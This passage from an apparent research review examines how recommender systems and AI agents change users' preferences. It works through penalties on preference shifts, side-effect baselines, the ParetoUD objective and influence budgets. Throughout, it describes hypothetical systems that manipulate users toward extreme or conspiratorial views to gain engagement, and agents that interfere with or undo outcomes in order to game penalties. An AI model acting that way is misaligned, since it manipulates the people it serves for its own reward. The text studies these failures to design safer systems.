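In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), the same researchers add friends who influence one another. After she stops clicking, the recommender can still affect her through friends who haven't stopped. Her recovery in both models depends on the assumptions that something keeps pulling her back to her original opinion and that she can tell how far she has drifted. But if some users do behave like this, a forecaster who assumes users are passive will overestimate the drift and may also mistake deliberate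 restraint for a loss of interest.

The preference-discovery account doesn't require tastes to change. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn what they like from what they have consumed, though more experience doesn't always teach them more. For example, someone who has only heard jazz played on the piano can't tell whether she likes jazz or the piano. If a new recommender plays her a jazz trumpeter, her choices may change because she has learned more about the tastes she already had. Carroll and colleagues' method uses "preferences" to mean whatever drives a person's choices at the moment, so the change would probably count as a preference shift.

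### What real data can confirm

Real data can show whether a model predicts choices. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026), for example, fits a model to the 11th to 15th film choices of users in the MovieLens dataset and tests it on their 16th to 20th. Passing such a test is some reason to trust a model, but several of the accounts above could predict the same choices.

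Data can sometimes count against a model of how people's tastes change, even if they can't settle which model is right. In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) studied how about 52,000 users of the music service Deezer listened to newly released songs. Among people who heard a song at least 17 times, the chance that they would play most of it rose at first and later fell. Curmei and colleagues' mere-exposure equation has no such decline. It also moves a person's whole taste towards each new item, but Sguerra and colleagues point out that someone can discover the Rolling Stones and still like the Beatles. However, the *Ex2Vec* study grouped listeners by how often they eventually heard each song, so some loss of interest towards the end is unsurprising. Its data also record who played what, when and for how long, but not whether Deezer had recommended it.

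Experiments can isolate the effect of what people have already seen. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had 78 people rate the same 50 comics, ten from each of five genres. One group saw the genres in rotation, and the other saw all ten comics of one genre before moving on to the next. Average ratings of three genres differed significantly between the groups, by up to 0.57 points on a 9-point scale, though the session took less than half an hour. Either boredom or a change in taste could explain the difference.

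Ratings of the office comics differed by only 0.05 points overall, but the effects within groups were larger. Occasional comics readers rated them 0.55 points higher when the genres rotated, while daily readers rated them 0.65 points lower. The groups were small, but the result is a reason for caution about forecasts for whole populations, which can show almost no change when people's preferences are moving in opposite directions.

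Liu and colleagues ran their own experiment partly because public datasets generally don't record the sequence of recommendations each person received and how the person responded. Platforms have better records, but the recommender has shaped them. As *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) explains, the recommender uses its earlier estimate of an item's appeal to choose what to show, where and to whom, so a high click rate partly reflects how the item was shown. Inserting some items at random, as in the video dataset KuaiRand, partly solves this problem. Records may also omit the order of events. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news app, had data on the topics users said they preferred, the articles the app recommended and the articles users clicked on, but it couldn't determine whether a recommendation came before or after a click on the same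 day.

Large platforms can run experiments to check their forecasts of behaviour. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) tested a model of Netflix viewing by randomly changing how prominently titles appeared for five weeks, with about a million users in each group. Such an experiment shows how recommendations affect what people watch, but not whether their tastes change. Even a lasting change in viewing may have a cause other than changed tastes. When viewing on one platform stayed different after a promotional campaign, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) attributed this mainly to what the recommender had learned about its users, not to persuasion or habit.

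Some researchers now use language models as simulated users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has one profile based on a real person's history and another that changes as recommendations arrive. Such users can reproduce familiar effects, as when 50 of them in *SimUSER* (2025) saw only action and horror films and came to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. But a language model may be repeating what it has read about people, and *SimUSER* calls for further validation with other datasets.

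*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compares how interests changed over three months in records of real people and in a dataset of synthetic users. By its measure, real interests drifted at an average rate of 0.63 and synthetic ones at 0.17. Real interests also changed smoothly, while synthetic ones mostly stayed the same and then changed abruptly. If the simulated users in a recommender test behaved like these synthetic ones, a company could miss the slow, steady shifts it most needs to detect.

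## Penalizing preference shifts during training

A company that can forecast how a recommender will change its users' preferences can use the forecast to train a safer recommender. Carroll and colleagues do this by lowering the recommender's score when it moves preferences away from a course the designers trust. This penalty depends on how preferences develop, so it applies whether the recommender changes them because it gains from doing so or as a side effect. A path-specific objective removes the gain from changing preferences but leaves the side effects.

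### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues pick out a few ways preferences could change over time that they somewhat trust, called safe shifts, and treat large departures from these as suspect. They do this because defining harmful changes directly would mean anticipating everything that could go wrong. They expect any list of safe shifts to be incomplete, so the method will also penalize some harmless recommenders.

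The simplest safe shift is no change from a person's initial preferences. But people also change without a recommender's influence, and Carroll and colleagues want to allow for that. Ideally, they would use the preferences someone would develop if she could see and take in all the available content, instead of a small selection chosen for her. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they approximate her preferences with those she would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. They call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

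Let x_t be the item a user picks at step t, u_t her preferences at that step, and u_t^safe the preferences she would have had on the safe course. The distance between the two courses is

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe],

summed over all steps, where x · u is the value of item x to someone with preferences u. Suppose a user has come to value partisan articles at 0.9 but would have valued them at 0.1 on the safe course. Each partisan article she picks adds 0.8 to the distance.

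The formula compares the value of the chosen items under the two sets of preferences, so it can miss a large shift. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, which places preferences and items on a circle, a user's preferences might move from 130° to 270° and she might pick items at 200°. Those items are worth 0.34 under both her old and new preferences, so the measured distance is zero. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could substitute another measure.

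To train a recommender, they start with engagement and subtract ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from random-recommender preferences. Collecting terms gives a score at each step of

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)(x_t · u_t) + ν₁(x_t · u₀) + ν₂(x_t · u_t^random).

Carroll and colleagues made all three weights equal, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. Only the relative weights matter, so the penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three values: what an item is worth to the user now, what it would have been worth to her at the start, and what it would have been worth to her after random recommendations.

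### Higher scores, lower engagement

Carroll and colleagues first trained recommenders directly on their simulated users, with exact knowledge of how preferences change. They trained a myopic and a long-horizon recommender, each with and without the penalty. The scores are averages over 1,000 simulated sessions:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-recommender preferences | Sum |
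|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users' preferences visibly closer to both safe courses. Its engagement fell by about 30%, to less than the myopic recommender got without a penalty. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement would surely notice it. The penalty raised the myopic recommender's engagement, but this probably means little, because Carroll and colleagues call the behaviour of myopic systems under this objective somewhat arbitrary.

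The sum is weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize it. A score of 16.05 mainly shows that the training worked. Carroll and colleagues consider the sum a better proxy for real value than any of its parts, but the experiment can't test that.

The penalized long-horizon recommender also scored higher by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28). On average, users would have liked the items they picked more with their initial preferences than with their preferences at the time. The recommender's "distance" from initial preferences was therefore negative, so this measure isn't a true distance.

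Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environment so that a recommender would gain from manipulating preferences. They also made the two safe courses easy to reconcile, because users start at 130° and random recommendations lead them to 80°, which is close. An item at 105° is worth 0.91 to a user at either angle. An item at 270°, where the unpenalized long-horizon recommender drives users, is worth −0.98 to a user at 80° and −0.77 to a user at 130°. Avoiding 270° is therefore good by both standards, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when they conflict.

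### Training on forecasts

A real platform would have to train on a learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues trained long-horizon recommenders this way and tested them on the original simulated users, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The penalty lowered engagement by only 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48. Although the learned model's forecasts were rough, the recommender trained on them did nearly as well as the one trained directly on the simulated users.

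The same forecasts were less reliable for judging recommenders:

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on users, penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The errors made the unpenalized recommenders look better than they were and the penalized ones slightly worse. The worst recommender was overestimated the most, mostly because the model estimated its value under random-recommender preferences as 1.48 when it was really −1.83. A company relying on these estimates would still see that the penalty helped, but it would underestimate how much.

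The estimates correctly rank both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones, but they reverse the order of the two penalized ones, although Carroll and colleagues say the estimates preserve the correct order. The recommender trained on the learned model ranks first when that same model is used for evaluation. The difference is small here but could be larger on a real platform, where the model would have more errors to exploit and nobody could check its estimates against users' true preferences.

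### Staying near initial preferences

The penalty adapts an idea from research on side effects. A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase in its path if nobody thought to put the vase in its reward function. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study agents that receive

task reward − λ × deviation from a baseline state,

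where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable λ, the robot walks around the vase but still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and touching the dish doesn't get it there any sooner. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. With two of the three measures of deviation they tried, the penalized agents took the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

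Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. When the baseline is someone's initial preferences, the equivalent is lock-in, and adding other standards doesn't necessarily prevent it. Take Bob from Carroll and colleagues' later paper, and apply the penalized objective with equal weights over three steps. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist:

| Standard | Keep influencing Bob | Do nothing |
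|---|---|---|
| His preferences at each step | 300 | −80 |
| His initial preferences | 300 | −300 |
| The preferences he would have had if the system did nothing | −100 | −80 |
| Sum | 500 | −460 |

The penalized system keeps the person a conspiracy theorist, even in longer interactions. Without the initial-preference term, the system would let him recover in any interaction of seven steps or more.

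The initial-preference term can also prevent beneficial changes in taste. Suppose a listener values pop songs at 1 and jazz at 0.2. A month of jazz would raise her value for jazz to 1.5, while a month of random recommendations would raise it only to 0.4. The score adds her values under all three sets of preferences, so after the month of jazz, a jazz piece would score 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 2.1 and a pop song would score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The penalized recommender would therefore stick to pop, although she would have come to enjoy jazz more than pop. The same arithmetic would keep a recommender from giving her a taste for extreme politics, because the formula doesn't distinguish between good and bad changes.

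*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of side-effect penalties, drops the starting-state baseline because it implies stagnation, which seems undesirable in the real world. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude choice and don't want a system that actively keeps people the same. They still include initial preferences as one of several imperfect standards, so as not to rely on any one.

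### Whether random recommendations are natural

Random recommendations at least allow preferences to change. They remove the recommender's control over what people see, but they don't recreate life without a recommender, in which people search for things and ask their friends. They also reflect whatever is on the platform. If political campaigners flood a site with extreme material, a random recommender will show a lot of it, and the resulting change in users' views will count as natural.

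Random recommendations can also be harmful. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) simulates a recommender that never suggests harmful films, but users who reject its suggestions choose from a wider catalogue that includes them. In the action genre, users clicked on random suggestions 49% of the time and chose a harmful film 16% of the time. When the recommender suggested what users originally liked best, they clicked on its suggestions 78% of the time and chose a harmful film 7% of the time.

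Side-effect researchers have found similar problems with using inaction as a baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is disastrous for an agent driving on a highway. A dangerous baseline also leaves other harms unpenalized. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Likewise, if the baseline is random recommendations and they would have polarized a user, a recommender isn't penalized for polarizing her.

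An inaction baseline can also give an agent a reason to undo its good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In one of their tests, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so under some penalties the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a recommender might help someone lose a taste for gambling videos when she would have kept that taste under random recommendations. Gambling videos would still score well by the random-recommender standard, so the recommender would have some reason to revive the taste.

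Krakovna and colleagues avoid offsetting with a stepwise baseline, which compares the world with how it would be if the agent had not taken its latest action. The agent is penalized only once for each change, so it has no reason to reverse the change afterward. This worked well in their small test environments when they combined it with a suitable measure of deviation.

For preferences, however, a one-time penalty may be too small. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per degree of shift, and moving a user by 50° earns the recommender 1 extra point of engagement per step from then on. If the recommender is penalized for the full deviation at every step, it loses 50 points per step to gain 1, so it never benefits from the shift. If it is penalized only when it causes the shift, it recovers the 50 points in 50 steps and has a net gain after that.

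A stepwise baseline also removes the incentive to undo changes that the agent should undo. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that undoing an effect, or offsetting, is undesirable when it reverses something the task was meant to achieve, but can be desirable otherwise. In an example of desirable offsetting from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping and should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. A recommender that has made someone anxious should likewise try to reverse the effect.

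Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline. They also argue that designers must say which effects matter as well as measure their size, because some effects are neutral or good. This is a problem for safe shifts, whose main attraction is that nobody has to define a bad change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, make much the same objection to Carroll and colleagues' method. They find the reasoning promising but the execution lacking, because some users welcome the changes a recommender brings about, and comparing users' preferences with what they would have been under random recommendations can't show whether users welcome the difference.

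### Penalties on harm and extremity

More recent work mostly penalizes particular outcomes instead of preference change in general. Chee and colleagues' recommender maximizes

P(click) − λ × P(harmful choice).

If tastes never change, the penalty provably makes no difference, however large λ is. The recommender can't affect how tempting harmful films are to someone who rejects its suggestions, so it can reduce harm only by getting more clicks, which it was already optimizing for. If people's choices change their tastes, today's suggestions affect how tempting harmful films will be later, so the penalty does make a difference.

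Chee and colleagues designed a recommender that accounts for changes in users' tastes and tested it on simulated users whose starting tastes came from real film ratings. They counted a film as harmful if its IMDb parental guide had a "severe" rating in any category, such as violence or profanity. In all five genres, the new recommender got more clicks and led to fewer harmful choices than one that ignored changes in taste. For science fiction, clicks rose from 75% to 81%, and harmful choices fell from 5.4% to 3.7%.

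This result is encouraging, though the recommender had an exact model of how the simulated users' tastes change. It also reduced harm partly by changing those tastes, which Carroll and colleagues' penalty is meant to discourage. A penalty on harmful choices itself gives a recommender an incentive to influence people, and whether that is welcome depends on who decides what is harmful. Many adults, for example, would not want a system to steer them away from films with a lot of swearing.

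Other researchers penalize extreme opinions. In *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) design a recommender that balances clicks against such a penalty without knowing how users form their opinions. The designer sets the thresholds beyond which an opinion counts as extreme. The penalty is the same whether the recommender radicalized a user or she reached her views on her own, so the recommender can gain by moderating her views in either case.

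Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, also penalize departures from the opinions people would settle on without recommendations. They show that such penalties can fail completely if engagement has too much weight. Consider one user and one topic, and call the opinion she would settle on 0. If x is her opinion and y the slant of what she sees, the recommender minimizes

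q x² − e x y + r y²,

where e is the weight on engagement, r the weight on avoiding strongly slanted recommendations, and q the combined weight on avoiding extreme opinions and departures from 0. This equals

r(y − ex/2r)² + (q − e²/4r)x².

The recommender can make the left-hand part zero by matching the slant to her opinion. The remaining part discourages extreme opinions only if q is greater than e²/4r. If q is below that level, the recommender can score higher when her opinion is more extreme, despite the penalties. Doubling e, the weight on engagement, therefore quadruples the q needed to discourage extreme opinions.

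Mariano and Frasca prove that a condition of this kind guarantees stable opinions for many connected users and topics. They also construct examples that violate it, including some in which opinions become more extreme without limit. Their results assume that the platform can observe everyone's opinions and knows how people influence one another.

In all these designs, the platform chooses the standard, whereas in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, reactive users set their own limit on drift. *Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on a system's influence, both in total and at each step, measured against a baseline that suits the context. For a student, that baseline might be the influence of a human tutor.

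## Deciding which changes of preference are acceptable

People pay teachers, therapists and personal trainers partly to change their preferences. A good piano teacher, for example, helps pupils come to enjoy practising. An AI tutor or therapy chatbot should likewise change some of its users' preferences, and a penalty on preference change would discourage this. It is therefore not obviously right to aim for agents that have no influence on anyone's preferences, and designers need some way to tell which changes are acceptable.

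### Natural, constrained and privileged preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for agents that can change people's preferences and find fault with all of them. Four are the initial-preference, real-time, final-preference and myopic objectives. The other four are meant to do more about unwanted influence. One of these is the natural shifts reward, but an agent that optimizes it still pushes Derek into a miserable life as a poet, as described earlier.

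Judging by the preferences a person would have had without the agent doesn't stop the agent from changing her, so another objective adds a rule against it. The agent maximizes the real-time objective, but it may use only policies under which

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction).

The rule requires the person's cognitive states to develop as they would if the agent did nothing. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy is then to do nothing. Since cognitive states can include beliefs, a tutor following the rule could hardly teach a student anything she wouldn't have learned anyway.

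The rule also has a loophole, because it fixes only how likely each course of development is. Suppose the household robot's owner is equally likely to end up liking tea or coffee, and, independently, each drink is equally likely to be the easier one to prepare. The robot could steer her towards whichever drink is easier. She would still become a coffee drinker half the time, so the robot would obey the rule while deciding her taste in every case. Armstrong's condition that the average goal must stay the same had a similar loophole.

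Under a third objective, designers pick one privileged set of preferences, θ*, and judge everything by it. The best-known candidates for θ* are idealized preferences. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed serving what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. An older philosophical theory appeals to an ideal observer, who is impartial and, in one version, omniscient. Nobody can put a person in such a state and ask for ratings, so designers would have to guess what the ratings would be.

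Designers could instead give priority to the preferences a person has in one of their actual states of mind. Natural Bob would be a good choice and the ambitious Derek a bad one, but designers could tell this only if they already knew whose preferences to trust. Serving θ* can also eliminate it, as when Derek gets his wish and loses his ambition.

### A veto for every self

The remaining objective, ParetoUD, doesn't require anyone to decide which preferences are right. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that the agent could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction:

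EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable cognitive state θ.

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total rating of everything that happens under policy π, using θ for every rating. The condition resembles a requirement in game theory that nobody would do better by staying out of a deal.

Inaction always passes this test because it is as good as itself. To avoid settling for inaction when a better policy is available, the agent must also choose a Pareto efficient policy, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

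In Carroll and colleagues' example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor's stuck self, cook self and teacher self all rate staying stuck as the worst outcome, so ParetoUD requires the assistant to encourage one of the two careers, but it doesn't determine which. Its main attraction is that nobody has to compare the strength of one self's ratings with another's.

Such agreement may be rare. Suppose the system shows Bob a single conspiracy theory in the last of three steps. Influenced Bob prefers this to inaction, rating it −100 in total and inaction −300. Natural Bob rates it −80 and inaction 30, and his objection alone rules it out.

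Versions of a person who may never exist also have a veto. A version counts if any policy could produce it, including policies the agent would never follow. An AI tutor that could make a student hate Italian would therefore need the approval of the version of her who hates it, and might end up teaching her no Italian. As a system gains ways to change people, more of these possible versions have a veto.

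Even with all these vetoes, ParetoUD can make someone worse off. The man who always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for is an example. All his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one, so making him anxious enough to aim for three passes the test, and inaction is no longer Pareto efficient. But the anxious man rates his situation −5, and he would have rated it −1 if the assistant had left him alone. ParetoUD compares the two courses of events using each self's preferences, but it does not count the harm of becoming the anxious self.

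Carroll and colleagues work out the best behaviour under each objective:

| Objective | Natural Bob | Derek | Trusting user offered clickbait | Man who drinks too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts reward | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Shown clickbait | Made anxious |
| Constrained real-time | Left alone | Left alone | Shown ordinary news | Left alone |
| ParetoUD | Left alone | Left alone | Shown ordinary news | Made anxious |

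### Bob and the fitness coach

Carroll and colleagues also argue that looking for a better formula may not help. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI fitness coach can nudge her to work out, which makes her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana never wants a nudge. Energized Diana always wants one, even for times when she will be tired and won't want it. Her ratings are the same as Bob's:

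| | Coach does nothing | Coach nudges Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Energized Diana | −100 | 100 |

Many people would side with natural Bob, who wants the system to leave him alone, and with energized Diana, who wants the nudge. But the two cases have the same actions, ratings and rules for how the person changes, so any method based only on this mathematics must treat them alike. The real-time objective gets Diana off the couch but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while ParetoUD does neither. If the "correct" behaviour differs between the two cases, identifying it requires information that the mathematics doesn't include.

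Unless Bob's and Diana's ratings share a common scale, a designer can stretch or shift each self's scale freely, as long as the preferred action stays the same. Each self here rates only two actions, so the designer could give these exact numbers to any case in which the person objects to the influence beforehand and wants it afterwards. The numbers can therefore match even though a nudge to exercise seems less objectionable than being drawn into conspiracy theories.

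A more serious weakness is that the argument depends on having opposite intuitions about a pair of cases, and the intuition about Diana is shaky because she may just need a rest. Carroll and colleagues call leaving her alone roughly acceptable and are unsure about nudging her. But one convincing pair of cases is enough, and Diana could be replaced by a depressed man who wants to stay in bed and is later grateful to the friend who kept calling.

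A designer could choose a suitable objective by hand for a system that only coaches Diana. But a social media recommender affects people's hobbies, travel plans and political loyalties, so its designers would need one rule that handles all of these acceptably.

### Preferences about preferences

One reply is that the model omits meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, which are relevant to which changes are acceptable. Natural Bob would be appalled to become a conspiracy theorist, while tired Diana may wish she wanted to exercise. Ashton and Franklin criticized penalties on preference shifts for ignoring meta-preferences.

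Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can only indirectly express what people want their preferences to become, and suggest letting reward functions rate the change from one set of preferences to another. Suppose tired Diana gives 150 points to becoming energized, and natural Bob gives −150 to becoming a conspiracy theorist. The first nudge is then worth 50 to tired Diana, compared with 10 for inaction, while the first conspiracy theory is worth −250 to natural Bob. The rewards now differ between the two cases, so a rule can treat them differently.

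The reply therefore works for Bob and Diana, but someone could construct another pair whose meta-preferences also match. A woman who has drifted away from a harmful cult may wish for her old devotion as sincerely as Diana wishes for energy. To distinguish the two women, a designer would have to include what each wants to care about, or how she came to want it. Adding such facts improves the model, but deciding which ones to add takes a moral judgement. The identifiability argument thus counts only against formulas that ignore what preferences are about and where they came from.

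Meta-preferences can also change. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will probably be glad that someone changed his mind. The economist David George argued in 2001 that most preference changes leave people's meta-preferences alone, and that we can still judge people's welfare as long as the two don't change together. An agent rewarded for satisfying meta-preferences would have a reason to change both preferences and meta-preferences. Asking people about their meta-preferences might not give the agent reliable answers either. For example, Natural Bob might say yes to keeping an open mind and no to reading conspiracy theories.

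### Choosing for a future self

Philosophers have mostly studied changing preferences in people who make choices for themselves. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the source of the poet example, discusses a theory that people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to their future ones. Carroll and colleagues consider this theory broadly equivalent to the initial-preference objective. Parfit also rejected the idea that people could in practice judge their lives from outside time, because they make every judgement at a particular moment.

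An assistant that serves someone's initial preferences will eventually serve preferences she no longer has. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper attributes to Parfit the thesis that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, but has doubts about Parfit's argument for it. If the thesis is right, Derek's old ambition gives the assistant no reason to keep him writing poetry he hates.

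Whether a change of preference is acceptable may depend on the kind of desire involved. *Past Desires and Well-being* distinguishes conditional desires, which a person wants fulfilled only if she still has them, from unconditional ones. Someone who wants tea tomorrow usually wants it only if she still feels like tea then. Alice wanted her assistant to refuse unhealthy food even if she changed her mind, so her desire was unconditional. The philosopher H. E. Baber holds that fulfilling a person's past unconditional desires can add to her well-being now. *Past Desires and Well-being* argues that people who define well-being as the fulfilment of desires have to reject this view.

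This distinction helps explain why choosing preferences by date works badly. Under the initial-preference objective in its simple form, the AI honours both Alice's request and a taste for tea, whatever she wants later. Under the real-time objective, it stops honouring either one once her preferences change.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Bykvist's answer is that she should judge each life only by how she would feel about it while leading it. Suppose she would rate marriage 4 and single life 6 if married, but marriage 8 and single life 3 if single. On this view, she should compare 4 with 3 and marry.

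An assistant following ParetoUD would do whatever counted as inaction. If inaction left her single, her married self would veto a marriage, and if a wedding was already going ahead, her single self would veto calling it off.

Bykvist's approach seems sensible for marriage but alarming for Bob, who would rate life as a conspiracy theorist 100 and his natural life 10. Carroll and colleagues object that it relies on the judgement of future selves, which is questionable if someone has manipulated them. The danger is greater when an assistant makes the choice and its score depends on what the later self thinks.

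*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and making choices using a weighted average of their values. Pettigrew wrote the book after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, a choice on which a person's present values may conflict with the values she would have as a parent.

If influenced Bob has weight w and natural Bob has weight 1 − w, one step of influence is worth 200w − 100 and inaction is worth 10 − 110w, so influence is better if w is more than about 0.35. A designer could therefore leave Bob alone and nudge Diana by giving influenced Bob little weight and energized Diana more. But the designer would then be making the moral judgement by choosing the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that reassessing even reasonable weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans. The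 philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that choices that change the self have any rational basis, and did not find Pettigrew's solution convincing.

Government nudges are closer to the AI case, because someone else does the influencing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, addresses the objection that people may approve of a nudge only because it has changed their values, as Bob would after being influenced. Under Pettigrew's stronger test, people must approve of the nudge both before and after it changes them. Unambiguous desirability extends this idea to policies with many steps.

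However, Pettigrew's test uses overall judgements in which people already give some weight to the values they hold at other times. If tired Diana gives her energized self 40% of the weight, the nudge is worth −20 to her and inaction −34, so she approves of the nudge even though she dreads it. Natural Bob might give his conspiracy-theorist self no weight. This test seems more promising than giving every reachable self a veto, because the person concerned sets the weights. But an agent would still have to learn those weights, and could try to change them.

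### How a preference came about

Even if a person approves of a preference change both before and after it happens, the change may not be acceptable if the process that caused it was objectionable. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) notes that preference change raises questions about autonomy that philosophers have hardly considered.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines one suspicious process. In the fable behind the title, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences that change this way, without the person intending it, "adaptive preferences". The kitchen robot that keeps a player away from the plates until she comes to like handling onions would produce something very similar, since she would be content only because the robot took away the alternative.

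Adaptive preferences also count against using natural development as a standard. If a woman has stopped wanting a career because nobody would hire her, an agent that must preserve natural development cannot help her want one again. But adapting to circumstances is not always a defect, since an injured runner who comes to prefer swimming seems to have coped well.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable and that some changes in them are legitimate while others are not. On this view, an AI system can wrong someone by manipulating them into an illegitimate change or by locking in their values and so preventing a legitimate one.

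Ammann suggests judging a change partly by how far the person determines it for herself. This criterion helps distinguish natural Bob from someone who hires a fitness coach and asks for tough treatment. It doesn't settle what to do about Alice, who freely asked her assistant to refuse her future orders and may just as freely order a burger later.

### Budgets for influence

*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, turns several of these concerns into constraints on an agent. They describe preferences as layered, from immediate wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. The system should promote the person's well-being, as best it can estimate this, but only in ways that satisfy five "meta-preferences", which here means limits on how a system may change someone.

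| Meta-preference | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between layers of preference |
| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction when the person looks back at the end |
| Bounded influence | Departure of preferences from a baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options when the system is unsure what the person wants |

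For bounded influence, let Δₜ be the distance at step t between the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy and under a baseline policy. The agent must satisfy

Σ Δₜ ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ for every t,

where B is a budget for total influence and δ is a limit at each step. With a human tutor as the baseline, an AI tutor could change a student as much as a human would without using any of its budget.

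*Constructive Alignment* presents its cap, δ, as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula as written limits how far preferences can be from the baseline at any time. An agent could shift someone's preferences by the full δ in one step, but could never shift them further, however slowly it went. A speed limit would cap how much the distance from the baseline changes from one step to the next.

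The total budget counts a lasting change again at every step. If B is 30, a permanent shift of 2 points uses up the budget in 15 steps. Over a long enough horizon, the budget would therefore rule out any permanent departure from the baseline, even a small and welcome one. The caps also compare averages, so a recommender that was equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or the far right could appear not to have influenced her. Kanwal and Tran offer the mathematics as a sketch, and these problems look fixable.

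A distance doesn't show whether a change is good, so much depends on the other constraints. Epistemic integrity may best distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not affect hers. But this constraint is strict. The expected error in each relevant belief must never rise from one step to the next, which could stop a teacher from using a temporary simplification.

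An agent could satisfy some of the constraints in the wrong way. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's final preferences, and influenced Bob endorses everything that happened to him. The agent could achieve inner coherence in Alice by getting her to stop caring about her health, which would end the conflict between her values and her appetite. Kanwal and Tran want short-term choices to support deeper commitments, but the measures they suggest count only how much the layers disagree.

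They criticize ParetoUD as so conservative that it would often recommend inaction. Three of their own constraints can be looser because designers set the tolerances for inner coherence and reflective endorsement and the limits on influence, but the paper doesn't specify how large these should be. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. A designer would have to recognize such cases before choosing the baseline.

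### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the basic target of alignment. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which they cannot always weigh on a single scale, so a reward function may leave out much of what matters to them. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, describes how to pursue preferences but doesn't determine which ones are acceptable. And when someone's preferences change or conflict between contexts, it is unclear what aligning a system with her means.

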